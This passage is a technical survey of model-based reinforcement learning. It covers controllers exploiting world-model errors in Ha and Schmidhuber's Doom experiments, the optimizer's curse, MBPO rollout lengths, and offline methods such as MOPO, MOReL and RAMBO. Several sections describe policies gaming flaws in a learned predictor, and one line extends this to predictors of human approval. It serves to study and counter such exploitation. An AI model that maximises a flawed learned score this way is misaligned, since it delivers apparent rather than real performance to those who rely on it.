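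Suppose there are only two curves, and the one for "the monster fires" has a weight of 10%. At a temperature of 1.15, the weight rises to 13%. At 0.5 it falls to 1.2%, and at 0.1 it is about one in 3.5 billion, so the monster practically never fires.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game over 100 episodes. The ± figures show how much scores varied between episodes.

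| Temperature | Score inside the predictor | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. Almost any controller got a nearly perfect score, so the search couldn't tell good controllers from bad ones, and the one it chose did no better than random play in the real game. This failure differs slightly from the vanishing fireballs, because the controller didn't have to do anything special to benefit from the error.

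At higher temperatures the fireballs return, and tricks that depend on a precise sequence of predictions become unreliable. If a trick needs twenty particular predictions in a row, and random sampling has a 5% chance of spoiling each one, the trick works only $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of the time. Real dodging doesn't depend on one exact sequence, so its score falls less. The search averages each controller's score over 16 episodes, so it then tends to favour dodging.

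A higher temperature also makes the simulated game harder and less realistic. Fireballs move more erratically, and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. At a temperature of 1.30, the controller's average in the real game fell to 753, though its scores varied much less.

The temperature is also hard to choose without the real game. The score inside the predictor falls with every increase in temperature, so an engineer who relied on that score would choose 0.1, which did worst in the real game. Test episodes there were needed to find that 1.15 works best.

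The difference between 868 and 1,092 is about three times its standard error, so luck in the test episodes is unlikely to explain it. But the table has only one result per temperature, and another training run might have given a somewhat different ranking.

Another limitation of randomness is that it affects accurate and inaccurate predictions alike, whereas later methods deduct reward specifically where they estimate that the predictor is unreliable. Randomness can also make a rare event more frequent only if the predictor already represents that event. If no monster had fired in the recorded data, the predictor wouldn't have learned to generate fireballs, and a higher temperature wouldn't have changed that.

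### Thin data and selection

Ha and Schmidhuber write that exploitation usually happens because the policy visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. *Deep SPI* (2025), a paper on improving policies safely with world models, calls this the out-of-trajectory problem. The same mechanism made a single batch of data risky for the helicopter.

A second mechanism works even when the data are equally good everywhere. Suppose an unbiased predictor estimates the value of 100 plans that are all worth 0, and its errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If an engineer chooses the plan with the highest predicted value, that prediction will be about 2.5 on average, although the plan is worth 0.

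The figure of 2.5 comes from the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 100 standard normal draws. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) puts this gap at 5.015, and by symmetry the highest draw is expected to lie half that distance above zero.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this kind of disappointment is quite general. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of plan $i$ and $\hat v_i$ its predicted value. Let $i^*$ be the plan with the highest prediction and $b$ the plan that is truly best. Then

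$$\hat v_{i^*}-v_{i^*}\;\ge\;\hat v_{i^*}-v_b\;\ge\;\hat v_b-v_b.$$

The first inequality holds because no plan is worth more than $b$, and the second because no plan has a higher prediction than $i^*$. If the predictions are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the prediction for the chosen plan is, on average, too high or at best correct.

The overestimate grows slowly as the search compares more plans. In the example with equal true values, it is 0.85 for 3 plans, 1.54 for 10, 2.5 for 100 and about 3.2 for 1,000.

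Running the predictor again doesn't help, because its error on a given plan stays the same. Ha and Schmidhuber periodically retested their best controller in 1,024 new episodes, which removes most of the luck in its score from the 16 episodes used in the search. But in the Doom task those retests also took place inside the predictor, so they couldn't reveal its errors.

A plan can be overestimated and still be a good choice. Suppose the true values of the 100 plans also vary, following a standard normal distribution, and the errors are as before. The highest prediction is then about 3.5 on average, and the plan with that prediction has a true value of about 1.8. The engineer gets only half the predicted value, but a plan chosen at random would be worth 0 on average.

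For selection to matter, the errors also have to differ between plans. Smith and Winkler give an example in which two options are equally good and an analyst is equally likely to overrate or underrate each by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the analyst has a 75% chance of overrating at least one option, and will then choose an overrated one. If the errors are always the same for both options, the chosen option is not overestimated on average.

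Plans inside a world model often pass through the same states, so they share errors. Thousands of evolved controllers are therefore equivalent to far fewer independent draws. In the extreme case where no monster in the model ever fires, the predictor overrates nearly every plan, and selecting the best-scoring one adds little to the overestimate.

Thin data makes prediction errors larger, and selection favors plans whose value is overestimated. Suppose all 100 plans are again worth 0, but 50 lie close to the training data and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the other 50 lie far away and have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest predicted value is about 0.2 in the first group and 2.2 in the second. The engineer will almost always choose a plan far from the data, even though those plans are no better.

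*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which several standard precautions fail against this combination. The model is accurate on average, the historical data come from randomly assigned treatments, and the analyst uses separate samples to choose a treatment and estimate its benefit. But, as in the walk with the pit, a badly fitting straight line predicts the best result for the most extreme choice, where data are sparse. That choice has a large predicted benefit but no real benefit. The example is artificial, but the paper argues that ordinary linear regression can behave similarly when there are many variables.

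Smith and Winkler recommend moving every prediction towards what the decision maker expected beforehand. In the example where true values vary as much as the errors, this means halving each prediction, which removes the overestimate. The same plan still looks best, though, because halving every prediction leaves their order unchanged. To change the choice, the engineer has to know which predictions are less reliable and reduce those more. Ben-Haim raises the practical difficulty that someone has to supply the probability distributions these corrections depend on.

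The same selection effect can occur with any learned score that a policy tries to maximise, including a predictor of human approval.

### The loop they proposed

Ha and Schmidhuber didn't expect random play to suffice for harder tasks, where it would miss the places that only a skilled agent can reach. They proposed this loop:

1. Start with a random predictor and a random controller.
2. Run the controller in the real environment many times and save its actions and observations. The controller may also learn during these runs.
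3. Train the predictor on the recordings, so that it predicts the next observation, the reward, the next action and whether the episode ends.
4. Return to step 2 if the system can't yet do the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber ran only one pass, using data from random actions, and left repeated passes to future work. Their experiments therefore don't show whether more passes would have removed the exploits. Ross and Bagnell's helicopter results give some reason to expect that they would.

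The loop differs from the helicopter method in how it finds new states. Ross and Bagnell drew half of their data from a fixed exploration distribution, while Ha and Schmidhuber suggested rewarding the controller for reaching states that the predictor gets wrong, which they call curiosity. Prediction error reflects both missing knowledge and inherent randomness, as Chen and colleagues note, so rewarding it could draw the controller towards outcomes that no amount of data would make predictable.

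Predicting the next action would free the small controller to concentrate on harder skills. Once the controller had learned to walk, for example, the predictor would learn to imitate its walking. Ha and Schmidhuber also worried that their recurrent network was too small to store everything recorded over many rounds, and that training on new data might erase what it had already learned.

### Random play since then

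A more recent experiment supports their doubts about random play. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) trained language models to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Before reinforcement learning, each model learned to predict the effects of its moves from recordings of its own play. Models trained on recordings of uniformly random moves instead performed substantially worse after reinforcement learning.

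Sokoban is hard for random play because the player can push boxes but not pull them. A few random pushes can leave a box stuck in a corner, and the rest of the episode then contains little about how to solve the puzzle. But the random version also replaced the model's written reasoning with one fixed sentence, which may explain part of the drop.

Recording only skilled play has the opposite weakness. Chen and colleagues found that predictors trained only on expert data made larger errors at test time, because experts show few ways of doing a task and rarely reach the situations a less skilled policy has to handle.

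## Simulated walking robots: limiting how far the predictor is trusted

Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop of collecting data and refitting the predictor, but ran only one pass. Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues had run a similar loop the year before, in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017). Their simulated robots were a swimmer, a one-legged hopper, the half cheetah and a four-legged "ant".

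The predictor was a neural network, first trained on random actions, that took the robot's state and an action and predicted how the state would change over a fraction of a second. The controller drew many action sequences at random, used the network to predict the outcome of each, and picked the one with the highest predicted reward. It carried out only the first action, then planned again from the robot's new state. Engineers call this model predictive control. Every plan starts from a real state and covers only a few steps, so prediction errors have little time to build up.

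With such short plans, the controller could do a lot with a predictor trained on random data. The ant's predictor learned from 700 random runs of 1,000 steps each, or just under four hours of simulated time. The controller could then steer the ant along paths the ant had never followed in training, without refitting the predictor. The same approach worked for the swimmer and the half cheetah, including on curves and U-turns.

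When the task was to run forward as fast as possible, Nagabandi and colleagues did refit the predictor. For the half cheetah, they began with ten random runs and added nine runs of the current controller in each of seven rounds. Each training batch contained 10% random data and 90% controller data. They compared several mixtures on the swimmer and the half cheetah, and those with mostly controller data gave significantly higher reward, though they show this as learning curves and don't quantify the gain. Starting with more random data improved early performance, but runs that started with little of it also performed well by the end.

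The half cheetah performed worse when the controller planned further ahead. Over 100 steps, the predicted position of its body drifted from the true one. It also performed badly with very short plans, perhaps because the controller acted greedily and put the robot in states it couldn't recover from. The hopper managed two or three hops and then stopped improving.

Final rewards stayed below those of model-free methods, which learn from real experience without a predictor of the next state. To close the gap, Nagabandi and colleagues trained a policy to copy the controller and then improved it with a model-free method. The combination needed one-fifth to one-third as much data as the model-free method alone.

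### A bound on the real return

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, asked how far a policy should rely on a predictor when it trains on imagined rollouts. Their method, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), became a standard baseline. They began with a guarantee for full-length rollouts, which depends on two quantities:

- $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error on states visited by the policy that collected the data.
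- $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest difference, over all states, between the action probabilities of that policy and the new one.

Both are total variation distances, meaning half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. If $\eta[\pi]$ is the real return (the discounted total reward) of a policy $\pi$ and $\hat\eta[\pi]$ its return in the model, then

$$\eta[\pi] \ge \hat\eta[\pi] - \frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[2\epsilon_\pi+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}(\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi)\right].$$

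The bound here limits how much the policy can change, rather than using the coverage ratio from the helicopter case. It relies on a worst-case assumption about any states that the change leads to.

Policy change counts twice because the proof compares the old and new policies twice. It first compares the two in the real environment, then compares the old policy in the real environment with the new one in the model.

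With a discount of 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and both errors equal to 0.01, the penalty (everything after the minus sign) is $4+594=598$. The largest possible return is $1/(1-0.99)=100$, so the guarantee is empty. It would still be empty if the policy didn't change at all, because the model error alone contributes 198. To bring the penalty down to 10, both errors would have to be about 0.00017.

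### Why short rollouts

Much of this penalty comes from letting errors build up over a whole episode. Janner and colleagues therefore considered branched rollouts, which start from a state that the old policy reached in the real environment and follow the new policy for only $k$ steps in the model. After collecting terms, the penalty becomes

$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+2\epsilon_\pi+k(\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi)\right].$$

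Longer rollouts depend less on which states the old policy visited, which shrinks the part with $\gamma^k$. They also use more model predictions, each of which can be wrong, and this increases the part with $k$. One extra step lowers the first part of the bracket by at most $\epsilon_\pi$ and raises the second by $\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi$. The penalty is therefore always smallest at $k=0$, which, if the bound is taken literally, means the model should not be used at all.

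Janner and colleagues suspected that this was too pessimistic, because the bound assumes that model error grows with policy change at a fixed, worst-case rate. To measure the actual rate, they trained a model on data from one policy, kept improving the policy without retraining the model, and recorded the model's error on each new version. The error grew as the policy moved away from the original, but more slowly when the model had more training data. More data from the old policy therefore also improved predictions for policies close to it.

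They then replaced the worst-case assumption with an estimate of the model's error on the new policy,

$$\epsilon_{m'}\approx\epsilon_m+\epsilon_\pi\frac{d\epsilon_{m'}}{d\epsilon_\pi},$$

where the derivative is the measured rate of growth. The penalty for a branched rollout is now

$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+k\,\epsilon_{m'}\right].$$

Another step in the model now reduces the penalty as long as $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ is larger than $\epsilon_{m'}$. With a policy change of 0.01 and a model error of 0.009, the best length is 11 steps.

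This is still far from a useful guarantee. In the same example, going from 0 to 11 steps lowers the penalty only from 200 to 199, and no policy can earn more than 100. The growth rate was also measured for small policy changes, so it may not hold for large ones. The calculation supports using short rollouts, but an engineer still has to find the right length by experiment.

### The algorithm and its results

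MBPO works as follows:

1. Fit seven neural networks to all the real data so far, giving each a different random resample of the data. Each network predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward.
2. Take one step in the real environment with the current policy and save the result.
3. Draw states at random from the saved data. From each one, run the current policy for $k$ steps in the model, using a randomly chosen network for each prediction.
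4. Update the policy 20 to 40 times on the imagined data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 1,000 real steps, then return to step 1.

The random choice of network makes it harder for the policy to exploit one network's mistakes, since networks trained on different resamples tend to disagree where data are scarce. Starting from saved states also lets the policy practise the late part of a 1,000-step episode without a 900-step prediction to get there. (Rollouts that start from key frames, in the later case of robot policies trained inside video predictors, use a similar idea.)

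MBPO updates its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free method that also learns to estimate long-term value. Janner and colleagues compared MBPO with SAC on its own and with several other methods, running each five times. On the ant, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. The hopper needed the equivalent of 14 minutes of real-time experience and a two-legged walker 40 minutes. MBPO's final performance roughly matched that of the best model-free methods.

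The extra policy updates explain little of this gain. When Janner and colleagues gave SAC the same number of updates per real step but no imagined data, it learned only slightly faster than usual.

They also varied the rollout length on the hopper. The best schedule lengthened rollouts gradually from 1 step to 15, but using single steps throughout kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but gave worse policies, and at 500 steps the predictions were too poor for effective learning. They refitted the model regularly on new data in every run, so refitting alone wasn't enough to make long rollouts useful.

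Ha and Schmidhuber found that a policy exploited its model in Doom, but Janner and colleagues found no sign of this on the hopper, where returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated. Across all their tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return. They suggest that a policy may not exploit the model at all if rollouts are short enough.

That seems plausible for these tasks, but short rollouts can still lead to overestimated returns. After a one-step rollout, nearly all of the predicted return comes from the value estimate, which can have its own errors.

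### Fitting the model to the states that matter

MBPO fits its model to all past data equally, although only the current policy will use the model. The underlying problem is that better predictions needn't bring more reward, which Lambert and colleagues call objective mismatch. Besides comparing finished models, they tracked validation error and reward during training. On cartpole, with data covering the whole state space, the planner's reward peaked and then declined while validation error was still slowly falling, so using validation error alone to decide when to stop would have meant training too long.

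Giving training examples less weight the further they were from an expert's trajectory increased the reward when data were limited, although results became more variable with larger datasets. Restricting the data to points very close to the expert's path worsened performance, because the planner's randomness took the cart off that path, where the model had no training data. The method also requires knowing a good trajectory in advance, which is usually what the engineer is trying to find.

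In *Live in the Moment*, Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2022) used the current policy as the reference instead. They first measured MBPO's prediction errors on four simulated robots. The model was fairly accurate on average over all past policies, but clearly less accurate on the current one. Training saved copies of the model to full convergence barely reduced the error on newly collected data, so insufficient training didn't explain the gap.

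Their method gives each old policy $i$ the weight

$$w_i=\frac{1/\xi_i}{\sum_n 1/\xi_n},$$

where $\xi_i$ is the average total variation distance between its action probabilities and those of the current policy. If three old policies are at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, they get weights of about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The current policy is at distance zero from itself, so the formula doesn't work for it, and the engineer sets its weight with a separate parameter.

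Each policy acts for only a few steps before the next update, so data from the closest policy alone would minimize the mismatch but be too scarce to fit a model. The weights are a compromise between relevance and quantity. They also avoid the huge products of ratios that make importance weighting unstable over long trajectories, but they make the weighted error a biased estimate of the error on the current policy.

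Wang and colleagues report that the weighting made MBPO-style training faster and improved its final results on a range of simulated tasks. Part of the error they measured may remain, though, because a new policy can reach states that no old policy visited, and weighting the old data differently doesn't add examples from those states.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that fitting the model closely to one policy is tolerable when the agent has a single task, but becomes a serious problem when the environment changes and the agent needs accurate predictions for new behaviour. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, survey several families of remedies but still call the best way to learn the model unresolved.

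### Correcting predictions with recorded steps

Another option is to leave the model as it is and correct its predictions with recorded data. Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, start from an inequality for one round of training:

$$\text{real improvement}\;\ge\;\text{improvement in the model}-\text{error on the new policy}-\text{error on the old policy}.$$

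The recorded trajectories already show exactly what the old policy did, so there's no need for a model to predict it. Fröhlich and colleagues use the model only to estimate how the outcome would change if the state or action were different. If the record shows that action $\hat a_t$ in state $\hat s_t$ led to $\hat s_{t+1}$, and $f$ is the model's average prediction, then the corrected prediction for state $s_t$ and action $a_t$ is

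$$s_{t+1}=\hat s_{t+1}+f(s_t,a_t)-f(\hat s_t,\hat a_t).$$

Suppose a robot moves 0.8 metres for each unit of push, but the model predicts 1 metre. For a push of 1.5 units, the model predicts 1.5 metres, but the robot moves 1.2. If the record contains a push of 1 unit that moved the robot 0.8 metres, the corrected prediction is $0.8+1.5-1=1.3$ metres. The correction reduces the error from 0.3 to 0.1 metres, and eliminates it for the recorded push.

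With enough recorded trajectories and a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, the correction removes the error on the old policy, however bad the model is. If the policy is random, some of that error remains, and Fröhlich and colleagues' bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the rollout. The error on the new policy, which covariate shift causes, also remains. The correction reduces this error only when the new policy stays close to the old one.

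Fröhlich and colleagues added the correction to a modified version of MBPO and ran each method ten times with ten-step rollouts. The correction made little difference on four standard tasks in the MuJoCo simulator. On versions of the same tasks in another simulator, PyBullet, the modified MBPO learned little or nothing, while the corrected version found good policies quickly. They point out that the PyBullet robots start from a much wider range of states. Results on cartpole suggest that the modified MBPO has another weakness. It solved the task when the state gave the pole's angle directly but failed when the state gave the angle's sine and cosine, while the corrected version worked in both cases.

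These failures show that MBPO's success on the usual benchmarks doesn't necessarily carry over, even to tasks that look almost the same. However, the modified version differed from the original in several ways, such as training the policy only on imagined data and updating it less often.

The correction assumes that the policy changes slowly, that the environment is about equally noisy everywhere, and that the full state is visible. Fröhlich and colleagues therefore consider it unsuitable for methods that deliberately explore distant states.

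### Choosing the rollout length during training

Fröhlich and colleagues also found that single-step rollouts were not enough for the half cheetah, even when they kept the total amount of imagined data constant. This contradicts Janner and colleagues' finding that single steps are often sufficient, possibly because the correction makes longer rollouts more accurate and therefore more useful. If so, the right rollout length depends on the predictor as well as the task, and a schedule fixed in advance will often be wrong.

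*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts rollouts to the model's estimated uncertainty. In *Dual-Enhanced Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues adjust both the length and direction of rollouts. They train one model to predict what comes next and another to predict what came before, estimate how quickly errors build up in each direction, and extend the trajectory in the direction where errors build up more slowly. Backward rollouts can show the policy several ways of reaching a recorded state.

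They also limit how much the forward model changes at each refit. The fitting objective puts most weight on accuracy early in training, then shifts weight toward staying close to the previous model, because a sudden change in predictions can disrupt a policy that already works. On five MuJoCo tasks, they report faster learning than earlier model-based methods and final results comparable to those of leading model-free ones. Any such rule depends on an accurate error estimate, though, and errors are hardest to estimate in states where data are missing.

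### A humanoid robot with little new data

A humanoid robot falls over easily, so trying random actions on it is risky. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) first train a policy in thousands of parallel simulations and fit a world model to the recorded data. In the new environment, the robot always takes the policy's average action, with no added randomness. The policy explores only in rollouts imagined by the world model, which start from recorded states and last 20 steps.

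This reduces the danger to the robot but widens the gap between the data and the predictor's use, because the new recordings show one action per state, while the imagined rollouts contain many others. To address this, Huang and colleagues build their world model on the known equations for the motion of the robot's body and use a neural network only for what those equations leave out, mainly contact forces and friction. They also end an imagined rollout as soon as the body's height, speed or tilt goes out of bounds.

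They tested this by moving a simulated Booster T1 humanoid from one simulator to another with different contact physics. The policy learned to walk at all the target speeds, including 1.5 metres per second, although the original training covered only speeds up to 1 metre per second. It needed about 40,000 time steps in the new simulator, or 800 seconds of walking.

The same procedure failed completely when an MBPO-style ensemble replaced the physics-based model. Huang and colleagues had trained the ensemble on the same data, but random actions in the imagined rollouts often fell outside that data. The ensemble then predicted impossible body heights, which made the errors in the value estimates explode. Starting from real states and keeping rollouts fairly short therefore did not protect the policy from the ensemble's errors on unfamiliar actions. The test used the same settings for both models,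 so a different rollout length or less exploration might have helped the ensemble. Even with the physics-based model, too much exploration made training unstable.

Huang and colleagues also tried the method on a real T1, starting from a policy that walked in simulation but failed on the robot. After 80 to 590 seconds of real data, the robot stood more upright and walked more smoothly. The process took several hours because data collection, model fitting and policy training ran one after another. It also needed a motion-capture system to measure the robot's height and a person ready to stop unsafe runs.

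## Fixed datasets: penalising predictions far from the data

Huang and colleagues could run their robot for a few more minutes to collect more data. In offline reinforcement learning, the engineer must train the policy from one recorded dataset, without any new interaction. If the policy exploits an error in the predictor, the engineer cannot correct it with data from a later run.

The usual test is D4RL, a public benchmark of recorded data. Its locomotion tasks use the simulated half cheetah, the hopper and a two-legged walker, with several kinds of data for each robot:

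- random: a million steps from an untrained policy
- medium: a million steps from a partly trained policy
- mixed (later papers call it medium-replay): everything recorded while a policy trained up to a set level
- medium-expert: a million steps from a fully trained policy and a million from a weaker one

A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

### Deducting reward for uncertainty

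Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, kept most of MBPO but changed the reward. They started from the harm that a single wrong prediction does. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the real value of following policy $\pi$ from state $s$. If the model $\hat T$ predicts the wrong next state, the resulting error in value is

$$G(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}[V^\pi(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}[V^\pi(s')].$$

Adding up these errors along imagined trajectories gives exactly the gap between the return in the model and the real return:

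$$\hat\eta[\pi]-\eta[\pi]=\gamma\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}[G(s_t,a_t)].$$

The states in this sum come from the model, so the engineer can sample them. But $G$ depends on the real environment and is unknown. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, $G$ can't exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. Suppose $u(s,a)$ is an upper bound on that distance. The policy then trains on the penalised reward

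$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

and its penalised return in the model is never higher than its real return. With a discount of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, $\lambda$ is 99. An error bound of just 0.01 therefore costs 0.99, nearly all the reward a step can give.

With a perfect planner, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, for any comparison policy $\pi'$,

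$$\eta[\hat\pi]\ge\eta[\pi']-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi'),$$

where $\epsilon_u(\pi')$ is the discounted sum of $u$ along the trajectories of $\pi'$ in the model. The factor of 2 appears because the model may underrate $\pi'$ and the penalty then lowers its score further.

This bound does not include the learned policy's own error. Ross and Bagnell removed that error from their bound by collecting data with the current policy. Yu and colleagues need no new data, but $u$ must be a valid upper bound everywhere, including where there are no data to check it.

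In practice they had no such bound. They used the largest spread predicted by any network in an MBPO-style ensemble:

$$u(s,a)=\max_i\lVert\Sigma_i(s,a)\rVert_F.$$

Here $\Sigma_i$ describes the spread predicted by network $i$, and the norm turns it into a single number. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, so they tune $\lambda$, which should be larger if $u$ underestimates the true error.

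### Ending the episode in unknown regions

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, used disagreement between networks instead. They trained four networks on the same data, with different starting weights and a different order of examples, and measured the largest distance between any two predictions:

$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a)=\max_{i,j}\lVert f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\rVert.$$

If the distance exceeds a threshold, the state-action pair counts as unknown. In the model, an unknown action leads to an extra state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and where it receives a penalty of $\kappa$ at every step. With $\kappa=1$ and a discount of 0.99, the discounted future penalties from one unknown action add up to 99.

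Their guarantee depends on how soon the best policy would enter an unknown region in the real environment. Leaving aside errors in the known region and in planning, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T}],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps before the best policy's first unknown action and rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. With $R_{\max}=1$ and the same discount, the largest possible shortfall is 200. If the best policy stays in known territory for 300 steps, the bound is about 10, but if it leaves after 10 steps, the bound is 181. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can do much better.

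MOPO and MOReL treat a short stretch of uncertain predictions differently. Suppose a shortcut includes two uncertain steps and then earns 50 more points than the safe route. If MOPO deducts 5 points for each uncertain step, the shortcut is still worth taking. MOReL ends the episode at the first of these steps if the disagreement is above the threshold, so the policy is never trained on the steps that follow.

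*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that engineers can combine the penalty with the absorbing state. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses an absorbing state, but with a reward of zero instead of a large negative reward.

### Random data and better data

The table gives average scores over the three robots. The MOReL column comes from Kidambi and colleagues, and the rest comes from Yu and colleagues. "Copying" means training a policy to imitate the recorded actions.

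| Data | Copying | MBPO, no penalty | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 14.6 | 20.2 | 38.8 |
| Medium | 23.9 | 15.3 | 29.4 | 71.8 |
| Mixed | 20.5 | 39.8 | 53.2 | 61.2 |
| Medium-expert | 51.4 | 24.4 | 43.9 | 85.9 |

Adding the penalty raised MBPO's average score for every kind of data. Both cautious methods did worst on random data, although they still scored far higher on it than copying did. Individual results varied widely around these averages. On the hopper's medium-expert data, for example, copying scored 112, plain MBPO 56 and MOPO 24.

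The usefulness of data depends on more than the skill of the policy that collected it. MOPO did better on the mixed data than on the medium-expert data, and Yu and colleagues suspect that the medium datasets contain too little variety in actions for the model to generalise well.

Kidambi and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in a separate experiment, where they gave MOReL equally large datasets from an untrained policy and a partly trained one. Switching from the untrained policy's data to the partly trained policy's data raised the final reward from 2,354 to 3,642 on the hopper, from 2,698 to 6,028 on the half cheetah, and from 1,290 to 3,709 on the walker. The partly trained policies themselves earned only about 1,000, 4,000 and 1,000, so MOReL did much more than reproduce them.

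Planning in the learned model without the HALT state worked well at first, but on all three robots performance could drop quickly after a few hundred policy updates. With HALT, learning remained stable, and the return in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded the real return.

### Making the predictor itself pessimistic

Rather than estimate uncertainty, which they consider unreliable for neural networks, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, trained the predictor to work against the policy. After fitting it to the data in the usual way, they alternate between improving the policy inside the model and changing the model's parameters $\phi$ to reduce the loss

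$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\lambda V_\phi^\pi-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\left[\log\hat T_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\right].$$

The first term is the current policy's value in the model, with a small weight $\lambda$. The second measures how badly the model fits the recorded data $\mathcal D$. Making the model more pessimistic would worsen the fit where data are plentiful, but the second term doesn't constrain the first where there are no data. In the ten-step walk, a predictor fitted to 1,000 episodes, none of which reached +10, could learn that the door never opens and still fit the data just as well.

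The average score over the 12 locomotion datasets was 69 with this adversarial training and 58 without it. On random data, however, the average was 24, below MOReL's 39. Rigter and colleagues tried three settings on each dataset and reported the best, which requires testing in the real environment. Choosing the setting from the offline training run alone lowered the average to 65. For some datasets, the best setting had no adversarial training.

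None of these methods did well on AntMaze, a set of tasks in which a simulated ant must get through a maze and receives a reward only at the goal. In Rigter and colleagues' comparison, MOPO and MOReL scored zero on all six datasets and RAMBO averaged 11, while the best model-free method averaged 63. The researchers suggest that policies trained in a model may be too aggressive and run into walls.

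Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, object to RAMBO's alternating updates. Each update treats the other network as a fixed part of the environment, although the worst-case model depends on the policy. (Instability between two moving learners is the subject of a later section.) They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and anticipates the follower's response. The policy leads and the model follows, choosing the worst model that stays within a set distance of the best fit to the data. If $\phi^*(\theta)$ is the worst model for a policy with parameters $\theta$, the policy follows the full derivative

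$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi},$$

where $J$ is the policy's return in the model. Simple alternation uses only the first term. The second accounts for how the model will respond to a change in the policy. For convergence, the model must also learn much faster than the policy, so that it has nearly finished responding before the policy moves again.

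On nine D4RL datasets, their method averaged 92.8, compared with 82.7 for RAMBO and 95.9 for MOBILE, which penalises uncertain value estimates. When they added 5% random noise to the robots' movements at test time, their method stayed at about 93, while RAMBO fell to 66 and MOBILE to 85. The method's main benefit therefore seems to be robustness when the environment differs a little from the data.

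The game-theoretic update itself was tested on only one dataset, the walker's medium data. Simple alternation gave the lowest return. Anticipating the model's response helped only slightly until the update also accounted for the limit on how far the model may move.

Chen, Xu and colleagues also explain why the predictor should become more pessimistic. Some methods that can collect new data adjust the model to raise the policy's real return. When the real environment is unavailable, the same adjustment can only raise the return the model predicts, and the model may become less accurate.

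### A density penalty and preferences about realism

Rare inputs can also serve as the warning sign. Hao, Lu and colleagues built MoSim, a predictor whose structure follows the equations of rigid-body motion, in *Neural Motion Simulator Pushing the Limit of World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained it on uniformly random actions, then used it in place of the simulator to train policies.

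The predictor MoSim did fairly well when trained on random data. It was tested on half-cheetah trajectories from another method's trained policy. Over 100 steps, its error was 3.8 after training on random data and 13.0 after training on another agent's recorded experience. Over 16 steps, training on random data gave the larger error, 5.6 compared with 3.9.

Policies trained entirely inside MoSim came close to normal performance on three simple tasks. But on the half cheetah's running task, the score levelled off at around 100 and could then decline, because the policy moved too far from the random data as it improved.

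Hao and colleagues then fitted a second network to estimate how densely the training data cover each point, and deducted reward where the density was low. The score, counted without the deduction, no longer declined and rose above its previous peak. They present this as an initial result on a single task. Adding 1,000 real steps for every 5,000 imagined ones also stopped the decline, but the score stayed at around 100.

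A density penalty is less precise than MOPO's because it can penalise rare states that the model predicts well. For example, a robot moving slightly faster than in any recording may still obey the equations the model has learned, but the policy loses reward for reaching that speed.

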